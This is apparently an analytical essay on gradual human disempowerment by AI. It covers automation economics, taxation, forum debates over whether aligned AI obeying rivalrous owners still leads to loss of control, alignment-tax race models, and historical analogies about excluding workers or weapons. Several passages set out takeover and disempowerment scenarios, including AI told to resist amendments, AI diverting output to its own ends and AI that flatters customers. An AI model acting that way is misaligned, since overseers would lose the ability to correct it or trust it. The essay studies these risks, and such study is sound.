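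If an economy with an income of 100, of which 60 is wages, automated completely and grew tenfold, its income would be 1,000 and its wages would be zero. This would take about 14 years at the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations. A 6% tax on the new income would replace everything workers used to earn. Allowing AI to earn wages might change little, because AI workers that can multiply freely would compete their own pay down to roughly the cost of running them. They would have little left to save, and a government could tax what remained.

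This shows that there would be enough for everyone, but not that most people would get any of it. Many people own little beyond a home or a pension, and some own nothing. They would need a share of tax revenue, and the present tax system is poorly designed to provide it. In a talk entitled *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek observes that the entire tax system assumes that people have labour income. Governments would have to start taxing capital heavily at a time when capital could move to countries with lower taxes and voters could no longer exert pressure by withholding their work. Many countries could probably afford the 6% in the example, but whether they would choose to is a political question that the wage models don't cover.

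Including ownership in Barnett's scenario of scarce land changes who is at risk. Whatever pushes wages down also pushes rents up, so a family that owned a farm could become very rich while its labour became worthless. The people in danger of starving would be those with no land, capital or claim on the state, who could be most of humanity. Their starvation would be one of the worst things that ever happened, but the surviving owners would still be human and would control an enormous economy.

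Millidge argues the opposite in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025). The strongest reason to take this seriously is that ownership is a legal relation, and its value depends on the owner's ability to direct the property and the state's willingness to enforce the title. A shareholder who cannot follow what an AI-run company is doing has to trust its reports. If AI also runs the courts, the land registry and the police, the shareholder has to trust those too. Unlike someone with a valuable skill, a person who only owns shares has nothing to offer if the law fails.

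Humans' share of ownership can also shrink without anyone breaking the law. Suppose human owners spend part of their returns, so their wealth grows 15% a year, while companies accountable to no one reinvest everything and grow 18%. The humans' wealth relative to the companies' halves about every 27 years and falls to about 8% of its starting level after a century. By then the owners are also more than a million times richer than when they started, so their disempowerment is relative, not absolute. It becomes dangerous only if the companies can outbid people for something people need, or change the rules about who owns what.

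The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to about what happens to most people. The argument from ownership and taxes depends on a state that continues to act for citizens whose work it doesn't need, and the sceptics doubt that the state will do so. They disagree much more about humanity as a whole. If AI does what its owners want, automation by default makes a small number of people extremely powerful, and explaining how those people also lose their power requires a further argument about control.

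The models do support the earlier point that keeping AI out of ownership should cost a country less than keeping it out of jobs. Slower automation lowers output in Korinek and Suh's model, but neither their formulas for output nor Restrepo's depend on who owns the machines. Ownership could still affect a country's growth by changing how much of the income is reinvested, but a government can correct that by investing more itself. It can also spread the income through taxes or public shareholdings.

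## Whether rivalry is enough if AI obeys its owners

Automation could leave most people dependent on the few who own the machines. Humanity as a whole would lose power only if those owners lost it too, and it is hard to explain why they would if their AI is *aligned*, meaning that it does what the people it works for want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose power even if each AI system were aligned. Critics answer that an owner with an obedient AI has a strong motive to stay in power and a very capable assistant for doing so. Most of this dispute has taken place in forum posts and comments, so the probabilities given are guesses, but the reasoning is specific enough to check.

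### Two teams

In one online exchange, a defender of the paper proposed a very small model in which two teams of humans and AIs, A and B, compete for power. Both teams start with their humans in charge, and each team decides every week whether to keep them there. At the end of the week, only the stronger team survives. A's humans tell their AI to maximise the team's power. B's humans give the same instruction but add that the humans must be certain to remain in charge. The defender predicted that A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

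B's AI must rule out every plan that might make the humans lose their position, so it has fewer plans to choose from than A's AI. Its best plan can match A's but can't beat it. If the two plans are equally good, B's caution doesn't put it at a disadvantage. If B ends up even slightly weaker, it is eliminated within a week. The humans in A, meanwhile, lose their position without a rebellion, because their AI followed an instruction that left them out.

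A critic in the same exchange asked why only one team should survive. Rivals usually coexist, so it is more useful to ask how much power B loses relative to A, and whether it loses that much once or every week. The critic also rewrote B's instruction so that B's humans ask their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible. That AI can build the same factories and weapons as A's, just as fast, and let its humans decide how to use what it gains. Its only extra task is keeping the humans alive and safe in the meantime.

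The two sides mean different things by people being "in charge" of an AI. One meaning is that a person approves every order, which would slow B down in every contract and every battle. The other is that people can eventually use what the AI has gained, which would let B's AI run at full speed.

Another participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person and five AI workers, and the other employs ten AI workers. If all the workers are equally productive, the second company produces two thirds more, and investors will prefer it. This is a good argument that the person will lose their job. But the second company's shareholders are also people, and collecting the profits doesn't make the company less productive.

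### Copying the winning strategy

Christiano gave the general form of the critic's reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. "Stealing" means copying. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that its holders can decide later how to use it. If the assumption holds, humans who start with 30% of the world's resources should end up with roughly 30% of the influence, however ruthless their rivals are. Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments and described several ways it could fail.

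For instance, people can lose influence because they like to spend. Suppose an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to the future, while humans have 99% and devote only a tenth of theirs. The AI's share of future influence then rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, because the resources people set aside can grow as fast as the AI's. That is correct if people leave those resources alone, but their share will keep shrinking if they spend some of them every year.

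In the comments, Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to people will also defer to their mistakes, so it will do worse than an AI that is free to plan for itself. For example, an owner might veto a deal that looks reckless but would have won the market. People also can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that the owner didn't need to give such detailed instructions, and could simply ask the AI to make money and make sure the owner still controls the company and its profits. This seems right for owners willing to delegate nearly everything, but it means that the most competitive owners will also understand the least about what their AI is doing.

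A harder problem is that a force made up only of machines could release a plague without harming itself, and humans could not safely do the same. Some defenders of the strategy-stealing assumption accept this, and apply the assumption only once people have good protection against such weapons. However, if all AI were aligned, it is not obvious where such a force would come from, since its owners would also be vulnerable to the plague.

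### Whether the cost of control comes once or for ever

The *alignment tax* is the time, money or performance that people give up to keep AI aligned and themselves in control. In the two-team model, B bears this tax every week. The critic expected B to bear it only once and worked through an example.

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, are racing, and the winner takes everything. B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from −3 to +3 months. If B can align its AI without delay, B wins half the time. But suppose B has to stop for a month to work on safety, and the work has a 50% chance of success. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, and its humans keep control in only half of those cases. B's chance of winning with its humans in control falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

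More generally, if the delay is *d* months and the safety work succeeds with probability *p*, B's chance of winning with its humans in control is:

(3 − *d*)/6 × *p*

A second month of alignment work that raised its chance of success from 50% to 80% would reduce B's overall chance to about 13%, so more caution is not always safer in a race like this. Even the first month is worthwhile only if B would otherwise have had less than a 1 in 3 chance of keeping control. The critic conceded that these are poor odds for humanity, but argued that the humans lose because A's people didn't care about control and B's alignment work might fail, which is a problem of misaligned AI developed in a rush.

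A small loss that B suffers every week is much worse than a larger loss it suffers once. If B starts with the same power as A and loses 1% relative to A each week, it has 59% of A's power after a year and about half a percent after ten years. If B instead gives up 10% once and then keeps pace, it stays at 90%.

The defender expected the tax to continue because, even if AI were aligned, confirming this would take a lot of work. A careful team would have to test each new system thoroughly, while a careless one could release any system that seemed fine. An AI might also truthfully tell its owners that it could build a successor that would win them the contest but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. Owners who took that bet ten times in a row would have a 35% chance of still being in control.

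The critic answered that alignment might sustain itself. If the AIs are at some point trustworthy enough to work hard on keeping their successors aligned, people don't have to solve the problem again from scratch.

If AI stops improving much once it is mildly superhuman, the critic's case is stronger in one respect, because owners face fewer risky transitions from one system to the next and testing has time to catch up. But the critic's reply relied in places on extremely powerful AI to do the alignment research and keep people alive cheaply, and AI that is only somewhat better than people would be less help with either. In any case, a permanent disadvantage for owners who check their systems matters only because some of the unchecked systems are misaligned. It shows how rivalry makes misalignment more likely, which is a serious worry, but it doesn't show that competitive pressure is enough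 by itself.

### From a few people to nobody

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of the story rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the American and Chinese governments and the top AI companies would lose control of AI that obeyed them. There may be only dozens of these leaders. They would want to keep their positions, and they could ask a truthful AI where their policies were leading. They would also find it easier to cooperate because they would deal with one another repeatedly and could punish cheating the next time. At worst, they could shelter in bunkers while their AIs competed, and collect the proceeds afterwards.

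Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Davidson spent only a couple of days on these notes and calls them very rough, so the figure probably means little more than "much less likely". David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, is far more pessimistic. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that competition leads to a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned, and put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. The two estimates don't directly conflict, because Duvenaud's also covers worlds where alignment fails.

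Davidson's conclusion looks stronger if the rivalry runs to its end. Suppose that a hundred owners, each with an aligned AI, fight until one of them controls everything. The other ninety-nine lose their power, and the billions who owned nothing never had any. But the last owner has no rival left, so competition alone can reduce the number of people with power to one but not to zero. That would take something else, such as a war that kills both of the last two owners, an AI that was not aligned after all, or a winner who gives the power away.

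One of the paper's authors, replying to Davidson, thought that people might give it away. They might accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over their domain. If enough people made such bargains, others would have to do the same to keep up. This is possible, but an aligned AI would have no reason to demand control of their domain in return. The bargain requires either an AI with aims of its own or an owner who doesn't care what happens later.

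Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against this view. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the AI for particular markets. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so truthful AI loses market share. Governments adopt ideologies that justify whatever they are doing to keep up. They can't make binding deals, because verifying a promise would require each country's AI to inspect the other's code and training data, and neither country will allow this for fear of leaking secrets. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected. But in its main version, the AI diverts most of what it produces to its own ends, so it is not aligned. In the version where alignment is solved, companies neglect truthful AI for competitive reasons and delude themselves about it, so nobody gets a warning. Davidson thought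 this could happen but doubted the incentives against truth would be strong enough to prevent all warnings, since employees would want truthful AI and companies could use it internally.

Truthful advice may not help much, though. Another participant cited what the researcher Steve Byrnes calls the "conservation of wisdom", meaning that people who lack wisdom tend not to seek it. Hugo Chávez could have asked almost any economist whether price controls would be good for Venezuela. A ruler with an honest AI might likewise not ask it, or might switch to one with more pleasant answers. This makes it more plausible that particular rulers will lose power through their own mistakes. But they would all lose power this way only if they made similar mistakes, since otherwise the wiser ones would gain at the others' expense.

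### Whom the AI obeys

Kulveit's main answer is that the critics are wrong about who will give AI its orders. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit writes that advanced AI will probably not be one person's faithful representative, running on that person's own computer. A large company or a government will have built it, and by then weaker AI will already have changed how that institution works. An AI aligned to an institution might serve the institution's interests even where these differ from the interests of everyone in it.

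The same essay describes a "shell game" in which people keep moving the hard part of the problem out of sight. When told that automation will destroy people's economic power, they say the state will redistribute income. When told that the state will have less reason to listen to citizens it doesn't need, they say culture and democratic institutions will hold it to account. When told that culture may drift too, they go back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all three systems come to need people less at the same time, so each becomes less able to protect people just when the others depend on it to do so.

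This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects ordinary citizens to be safe. If wages disappear, for example, people depend on dividends and benefits. Anyone who loses these can't replace them by working and, like a pensioner who loses a pension, may have nothing. The criticism has less force against Davidson, who describes a small group of rulers that doesn't rely on redistribution or elections.

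Kulveit argues that those rulers can keep their formal power while losing actual control. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose forerunners have collected customs since about the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in setting the duties or spending the money. A president or chief executive might similarly end up approving whatever their institution's AI proposes.

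Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. The closest parallel would then be a violent AI takeover, followed by surrenders elsewhere. The example is also weak because the kings' power went to Parliament, ministers and voters, while the argument needs a case in which no person gains it.

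Davidson asked how government AI would become aligned to the state rather than to the people who run it. Those people could presumably foresee this and change the AI's goals. And even if the AI did serve the state's official purposes, those purposes include protecting citizens.

Ordinary political deadlock may be a better answer. One participant imagined a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some factions want its instructions to prioritize world peace, and others domestic interests. They settle on muddled instructions and then fight over amendments, and the AI ends up serving the growth of some part of the government while most people are permanently pushed aside. This scenario fits mildly superhuman AI well because it doesn't require great intelligence, only that each faction prefer the existing instructions to whatever its opponents would write.

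Deadlock alone is reversible, because the factions could still unite to change the AI's instructions once the results became bad enough for all of them. It could become permanent if they had also told the AI to resist amendments, which each faction might want as protection against the others. So a state that nobody controls is conceivable even with obedient AI. The main cause would be divided control, though, and rivalry with other countries would only make everyone more reluctant to pause and resolve the deadlock.

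In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) describes a route that relies more directly on competition. Owners find that supervision slows their AI down, so they tell it something like "make the most money" and leave it to act alone. Owners who insist on supervising their AI lose to those who don't. None of this requires the AI to be misaligned, disobey or conspire. Mowshowitz expects many AIs to become fully independent this way, and humans to eventually disappear.

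The step from unsupervised AI to independent AI needs more support. An owner gains speed by not supervising an AI, but gains nothing by giving up the right to its profits or the ability to stop it. Companies with no owners to pay could reinvest all their profits and slowly outgrow the rest, as in the earlier example of 18% growth against 15%. But somebody would first have to set up such companies, and governments would have to let them own property.

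### Whether states would gain by abandoning their people

A forum post from 2026, *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, applies the competitive argument to states and reaches a much more violent conclusion. ASI is artificial superintelligence, and the post assumes only AI that can do most human labour. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A country's global power comes from military strength and trade, which require labour and resources.
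2. Until now, a government that killed its own people has therefore weakened itself.
3. Once AI does most of the labour, power no longer requires a population.
4. Most capital and supply chains currently provide people with food, clothing, housing, entertainment and health care. A state that turned them over to weapons, industry and exports would become many times stronger.
5. A state that is many times stronger can overrun the others, so once one state does this, the rest must follow or fall.
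6. The others could prevent it only by attacking a nuclear power on the strength of a forecast, which is unlikely.
7. So most of humanity dies.

According to the post, a genocide could happen without anyone wanting one. Its author expected states to take over land, food and water for other uses, displacing and starving people. If people resisted, states might then kill them deliberately. One reader replied that inertia alone makes states unlikely to actively kill their own populations, but agreed that they could come to see every dollar spent on welfare as a dollar not spent on autonomous weapons and supercomputers.

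The fact that this would increase the state's power is only weak evidence that the state will do it. Rulers want power partly for the sake of other things, including their families, supporters and reputations. Soldiers, officials and engineers would also have to cooperate while the state still needed some of them. The post argues in reply that rivalry forces even decent rulers to act, so its argument depends on how large the advantage is and whether a weaker state can survive. Nuclear weapons may let a weaker state survive, since it could still retaliate even if it had fewer drones.

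If 80% of a country's output serves its people when AI takes over the work, redirecting all of it would raise the share available for weapons and investment from 20% to 100%, a fivefold increase. That fits the post's phrase "many times stronger", though a state would need time to turn hospitals and bakeries into missile factories. But an economy growing 20% a year grows fivefold in about nine years. If it first grew tenfold while people lived as they did before, they would need only 8% of output, and abandoning them would add less than a tenth to what was available for other uses. The temptation to abandon people is therefore greatest early on, when the state is also least able to manage without them.

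### What supporting people costs

How far a generous state falls behind depends on what it promises its people. The table shows a hypothetical country's output after 30 years under different promises. The country's output starts at 1 and grows 20% a year if it reinvests everything, and proportionally less if it spends part of its output on people.

| Spending on people | Output after 30 years | Output of a rival that spends nothing, relative to this state | Share of output going to people in year 30 |
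|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 237 | 1.0 times | 0% |
| 1% of output every year | 226 | 1.05 times | 1% |
| 30% of output every year | 51 | 4.7 times | 30% |
| A fixed living standard that costs 30% of output at first | 166 | 1.4 times | 0.2% |
| A living standard that costs 30% at first and rises 5% a year | 144 | 1.6 times | 0.9% |

A state that always spends 1% of its output on people ends up about 5% behind its rival, a gap that would rarely decide a war. A state that always spends 30% falls behind by a factor of 4.7, and the gap keeps widening. However, by then each person in that state receives 51 times as much as at the start, if the population hasn't changed, which is far more than is needed to keep people secure.

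A promise of a fixed living standard works like a one-time alignment tax. The state's output approaches 70% of its rival's and stays there, because the expense soon becomes trivial relative to the economy. Even if living standards rise 5% a year, making people more than four times richer after 30 years, the state never falls below 60% of its rival's output. In this model, the permanent disadvantage from a fixed living standard equals the share of output it takes at the start. A living standard that initially took 80% of output would leave the state permanently five times weaker, so the amount of economic growth before the contest becomes serious matters a great deal.

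People in the exchange about the two teams disagreed about that initial share. One estimated that feeding everyone would cost around 1% of world output. Another replied that food alone is a very low standard, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would take closer to 100% of today's output. Both could be roughly right, because bare survival is affordable almost immediately, but present comforts become affordable only after a lot of growth. Most of the gap in output between the state and its rival also opens early. In the fixed-standard example, the state has fallen to 75% of its rival's output after ten years. If people get through that period, supporting them is unlikely to make a country lose its independence, unless food and machines compete for land or energy that can't grow with the rest of the economy.

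Once support is cheap, a single owner may be able to provide it instead of a state. If the original living standard costs 0.2% of output, an owner with 1% of output could pay for everyone and keep four fifths of the money. Other powerful people would have to allow this, and the owner would have to want to do it. One commenter on Davidson's post doubted that many owners would. Some might prefer to spend the resources on new kinds of digital minds or on simulations of humanity's best moments, and consider that a better use of the energy than supporting people as they are now.

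### Whether handing over control is bad

Kulveit and colleagues mostly treat the transfer of decisions from people to AI as a loss. Davidson thinks it could be a very good thing, because people are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and an aligned AI could govern better by people's own standards. Davidson suggests that keeping humans in charge of the big decisions might come to look like leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old. Mowshowitz also accepts that people could deliberately plan a future they don't control and have it turn out well, but thinks this would be very hard, and that a good outcome is even less likely if they lose control by accident.

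It seems useful to ask whether people could take the decisions back. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate has given up control over the operation, but can refuse the next one. If people let AI run the courts and the budget but could still replace it when they disliked the results, they would have delegated their power without losing it. If they couldn't replace it, they would depend entirely on having got the AI's aims right the first time. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader took the more radical view that human disempowerment is acceptable as long as a better and smarter system takes over. This fits Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe better than Ord's.

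If AI obeys its owners, the more likely result is rule by a few humans, which could still be an existential catastrophe, although critics of the gradual disempowerment argument sometimes say it would not be. Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. One participant in the two-team exchange imagined one to three people holding nearly all the power, living indefinitely and fixing their own values in place. Such rulers could keep everyone comfortable with 1% of output and still waste the other 99% on monuments or surveillance. Humanity would then have permanently lost most of its potential, even though some humans were always in charge. If the rulers let others share in decisions, or if their rule eventually ended, it might be a terrible period that people recovered from. Past dictators have died, but one whose police and army are machines would have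 much less to fear from a rebellion, and might arrange a successor who could never be removed.

Davidson expects people to have time to respond, because a gradual problem becomes clearer as it develops. But the harm could become obvious long after it is too late to prevent. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who in early 2025 thought that an irrecoverable loss of control could be 1–5 years away and human extinction 10–20 years away. Whether or not those dates are right, people could be richer than ever in the years between losing control and going extinct.

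## What history shows about the cost of excluding able workers and new weapons

Feeding people becomes cheap as an economy grows, but employing them may not. If a country makes its firms use people where its rivals use AI, its disadvantage could grow every time AI gets cheaper. Several countries have kept able people out of work or been slow to adopt better weapons, and their history offers some evidence of how much this can harm a country. Most of them were worse off for it, but few lost their independence.

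### Why discrimination can survive competition

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), which treats prejudice as a taste that employers pay for. Suppose two groups of workers are equally productive, but prejudice has pushed one group's wage down to $80 a day while the other earns $100. An employer who refuses to hire from the lower-paid group pays $20 a day more per worker for the same output. A rival without the prejudice can charge less and take that employer's customers. As unprejudiced firms grow and hire more of the lower-paid workers, those workers' pay rises towards $100, so competition should gradually reduce both the prejudice and the pay gap.

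There are exceptions. A monopolist can afford to discriminate, and a firm with prejudiced customers may earn more by going along with them. The most important exception here is law. If the law makes every firm hire from the more expensive group, no firm can gain by hiring the cheaper workers. The discrimination still costs money, but it no longer puts anyone out of business.

In South Africa's gold mines, competition was eroding discrimination against black workers, so the white workers who benefited from it turned to the state. As Econlib describes, white foremen at first earned a premium because they shared the owners' language and work habits. Once black workers could do the same jobs for much less, the owners had a strong reason to replace white workers. White miners went on strike over this in 1922 and lost. Two years later, voters elected a government more sympathetic to them, which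 wrote a colour bar into mining law in 1926.

A law that reserved jobs for people would protect firms from domestic rivals in the same way. Foreign rivals could still undercut them, so the competition would then be between countries.

### The price of reserving a fifth of the work

Suppose a country reserves 20% of all work for people and gives the rest to AI, while a rival uses AI for everything. Suppose also that people and AI do equally good work. If AI costs half a wage, work that would cost $1 with people alone costs the first country 0.2 × $1 + 0.8 × $0.50 = $0.60 and the rival $0.50, so the first country's labour costs are 20% higher. If AI costs a twentieth of a wage, the figures are $0.24 and $0.05, so the first country's labour costs are 4.8 times as high as the rival's.

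In general, if a country reserves a share *r* of the work and AI costs a fraction *c* of a wage, its labour costs exceed its rival's by a factor of:

1 + *r* × (1/*c* − 1)

The penalty therefore depends more on AI's price than on its ability. If AI that costs half a wage also does 20% more work per hour than a person, the penalty rises from 20% to 28%. If its price halves instead, the penalty rises to 60%. In Jaffe and Sherburn's research tasks, a run of the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. At that ratio, the reserving country's labour costs would be about seven times its rival's.

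Firms pay for things other than labour, though. The table assumes that wages made up 60% of costs before automation and that the other 40% stays the same.

| Cost of AI as a share of a wage | Labour costs relative to the rival's | Total costs relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.2 times | 1.09 times |
| 1/5 | 1.8 times | 1.18 times |
| 1/20 | 4.8 times | 1.27 times |
| 1/100 | 20.8 times | 1.29 times |

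On these assumptions, total costs can never be more than 30% higher, however cheap AI becomes. That limit is probably too low in the long run, because machines and buildings also take labour to make, and a rival that automated their production would increase its cost advantage.

A high wage bill also affects a country differently than a firm, because wages paid to citizens stay in the country. If those citizens would otherwise be idle and the state would support them anyway, employing them uses very few extra resources and frees AI for other work. The country loses real output when people do the work reserved for them more slowly or less well than AI would, or when there are too few people to expand that work.

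So it matters which fifth of the work a country reserves for people. A country that reserved schoolteaching, which is supplementary work in Restrepo's terms, could build as many missiles as before. But if it reserved the construction of power stations, which is bottleneck work, its whole economy might grow only as fast as its supply of builders.

### Countries that kept able people out

The most detailed estimate of the cost of exclusion comes from the United States. White men made up 94% of doctors and lawyers there in 1960 and 62% in 2010. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much of the country's growth came from this and similar changes. In its model, each person has a different talent for each occupation and chooses the one that offers the best life. Barriers push women and black men into occupations that suit their talents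 less well. Employers may pay them less than their work is worth, which the model treats as a tax on their earnings. Bad schools and universities that won't admit them may make skills more expensive to acquire. The model also allows for tastes and social norms.

Hsieh and colleagues assume that the groups' relative innate talents did not change, and infer the barriers from each group's occupations and pay. They separate the two main barriers by noting that poor training affects a generation for life, while discrimination by employers affects workers of all ages at once. They then simulate the following decades with the barriers fixed at their 1960 level.

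Falling barriers explain 41.5% of the growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010. Easier access to training would have produced 36% on its own, and less discrimination by employers 7.7%, with a slight overlap between the two. White women account for 33.8 of the 41.5 percentage points, mainly because there are so many of them. The estimate is sensitive to the assumptions, and the share falls to about a fifth if people choose jobs by taste instead of talent. A much cruder calculation in the same paper attributes only 12% of the growth in total output, including work at home, to falling barriers, compared with 33% in the full model.

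Real earnings per person grew 1.8% a year over the period. Without the part that Hsieh and colleagues attribute to falling barriers, they would have grown about 1.1% a year and ended up about 29% lower. Yet in 1960, with most of the barriers still in place, the United States had the world's largest economy and was one of two superpowers. The Soviet Union, the other superpower, lost the Cold War even though most of its doctors were women. The two countries differed in many other ways, but wasting this much talent didn't prevent the United States from coming out ahead.

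The smaller figure of 7.7% may be the better guide to a ban on employing AI, since the ban would apply to AI that somebody had already trained. Exclusion protected the people it favoured at everyone else's expense. The study found that white men's wages ended up 11% lower than they would have been if the barriers had stayed.

From 1933, Nazi Germany dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from its universities, and during the war Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these two shocks to compare the value of scientists and buildings. A department that lost 10% of its scientists had a lasting drop in output of 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output usually varies), while one that lost 10% of its buildings had a temporary drop of 0.05 standard deviations. According to a summary published by the LSE,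 losing star scientists did particular harm, with the caveat that research now relies much more on expensive equipment.

Some of the scientists who left, such as Hans Bethe, helped build the American atomic bomb, so the policy strengthened Germany's enemies as well as weakening its universities. A country that refused to use AI would not give its rivals more AI workers, because they could already run as many copies as they could pay for. But it might lose the engineers and investors who wanted to build AI.

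South African job reservation is the closest parallel to a law that reserves work for humans, because the state specified which jobs were reserved. Econ3x3's *Decades on, the labour distortions of apartheid persist* (2026) describes a 1956 law under which white unions bargained for minimum wages high enough to price black workers out, and the labour minister could reserve categories of jobs for whites. It also reports that black workers needed a government bureau's approval to change employer, and that by 1967 the state was prosecuting nearly 700,000 people a year under laws that restricted their movement.

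*Legacy of apartheid* (Nesongano, Newman and colleagues, 2026), the research behind that article, compares these old orders with tax and payroll records from 2012 to 2018. In the industries and districts where the state had enforced the rules most heavily, the misallocation of labour was still 4% to 14% higher than in comparable places, meaning that more workers were stuck in unproductive firms while better firms struggled to hire. Firms there were no less productive on average. The results suggest that such a rule can harm a country's economy long after its repeal, though the places that ministers singled out may have differed in other ways. They do not show what job reservation cost the whole country while it was in force.

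Mariotti (2009), in *Labor Markets in South Africa During Apartheid*, dates the weakening of job reservation to the late 1960s and early 1970s, before most of the unrest and foreign pressure usually thought to have caused it. White workers were becoming better educated and no longer wanted semi-skilled jobs, so they gained when black workers filled them. White workers' attitudes to apartheid had not softened, and in the published version of the research, *Labour markets during apartheid in South Africa*, Mariotti found little sign that segregation at work declined.

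The competitive argument predicts this kind of economic pressure, which undid a discriminatory rule. But the pressure worked because the protected workers had better jobs to move into. If AI were better than people at nearly everything, people in reserved jobs would have no better jobs to move into, and would probably fight much harder to keep the ones they had.

### How AI differs from an excluded group

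In one respect, these historical cases understate how much a country could lose by excluding AI workers. A country gains a lot when it stops wasting its people's talents, but it can do so only once. Hsieh and colleagues calculate that removing every remaining barrier in 2010 would have raised US output by just 9.9%. AI labour has no such ceiling, because each new data centre adds more of it. In Hanson's model, even a modest preference for human servants would, after ten years, leave a country with less than a quarter of the output it could have had. None of the countries above fell nearly that far behind. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that a society with access to unclaimed resources, especially in space, could quickly far outgrow one without it, and that a race to outgrow rivals may be more likely than an immediate attack.

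In other respects, history overstates the economic loss from excluding AI. Much of the American loss came from wasting rare individuals, such as a potentially brilliant surgeon whom no medical school would admit. Copies of an AI model are interchangeable, so keeping AI out of the courts would not leave laboratories with less capable AI. The American barriers were also highest in skilled occupations, where they did the most damage, whereas a government could choose to exclude AI where exclusion does the least damage. Finally, people who face exclusion often stop acquiring skills, leave the country or rebel, but AI that does what its owners want would not.

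The politics of excluding AI would also differ. Women and black Americans campaigned for decades to get into the professions, and black South Africans made some apartheid laws unworkable by defying them. Aligned AI would not campaign against its own exclusion, but companies that wanted to use it would, and they might have a great deal of money. Voters whose jobs depended on keeping AI out would oppose them.

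### Firearms in Japan

The best-known story of a country giving up a superior weapon is about Japan. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who took power in 1603, deliberately reversed this. They concentrated gunmaking in a few places, controlled the smiths and ordered fewer and fewer guns, partly because samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. On this account, Japan returned to the sword for more than 200 years without being invaded.

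Historians of Japan, including Conrad Totman and David Howell, have disputed much of this. The shogun and the regional lords kept guns in their armouries, and farmers kept many more to protect their crops from animals. The shoguns cared more about controlling who had guns than about getting rid of them. Orders for new guns fell largely because the civil wars had ended. If so, Japan is a poor example of a state that turned down a military advantage on principle.

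Either way, Japanese weapons improved little while European ones improved a lot, and this did Japan no harm until a strong rival arrived. When Commodore Matthew Perry came with American steam warships in 1853, the shogun's government could not refuse his demand to open its ports. It signed treaties that limited Japan's tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts, and in 1868 its domestic opponents overthrew it. Japan remained independent and rearmed so effectively that it defeated Russia in 1905.

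Japan's rulers therefore lost power because the country fell behind, but the country itself survived. This is only partly reassuring for a country that discriminates against AI, because Japan stayed independent by adopting the foreign weapons. It also had several decades to do so, since the Western powers mostly wanted trade.

The Mamluks, a class of cavalrymen who ruled Egypt, looked down on firearms, according to the historian David Ayalon. The neighbouring Ottomans, who had plenty of them, conquered Egypt in 1517. Other historians note that the Mamluks did use cannon, and that one of their senior commanders changed sides during a decisive battle, so firearms may explain only part of the defeat.

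Keeping AI out of military decisions is closer to these cases than to job reservation, because the delay could make a country lose a war even if it does almost no harm in peacetime.

### A cost that Britain bore for sixty years

Some states knowingly accept a loss. When Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, British ships had recently carried about half of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that giving up the trade and suppressing it abroad cost Britain an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Naval, legal and diplomatic expenses accounted for only 0.05 percentage points. Most of the cost was lost business, including 0.55 points from the slave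 trade and its supplies and 0.54 points from exports to the British West Indies. About 5,000 British people also died in the effort, mainly of disease.

Abolition is a fairly good test of the claim that rivalry forces states to abandon costly principles, because Britain's rivals gained from its losses. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210%. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15%. The campaign also damaged relations with France and contributed to war scares with the United States and Spain. According to realism, the theory that states put their own security and power first, a state should accept such a loss only if the other major powers share it equally. Britain accepted it alone, and knew roughly what it was giving up, because opponents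 of the policy publicised the costs at every stage.

The patrols' effect is less clear. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) says that the patrols used over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly until Brazil, the largest remaining market, acted against it in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape give Britain more credit because it coerced Brazil into acting.

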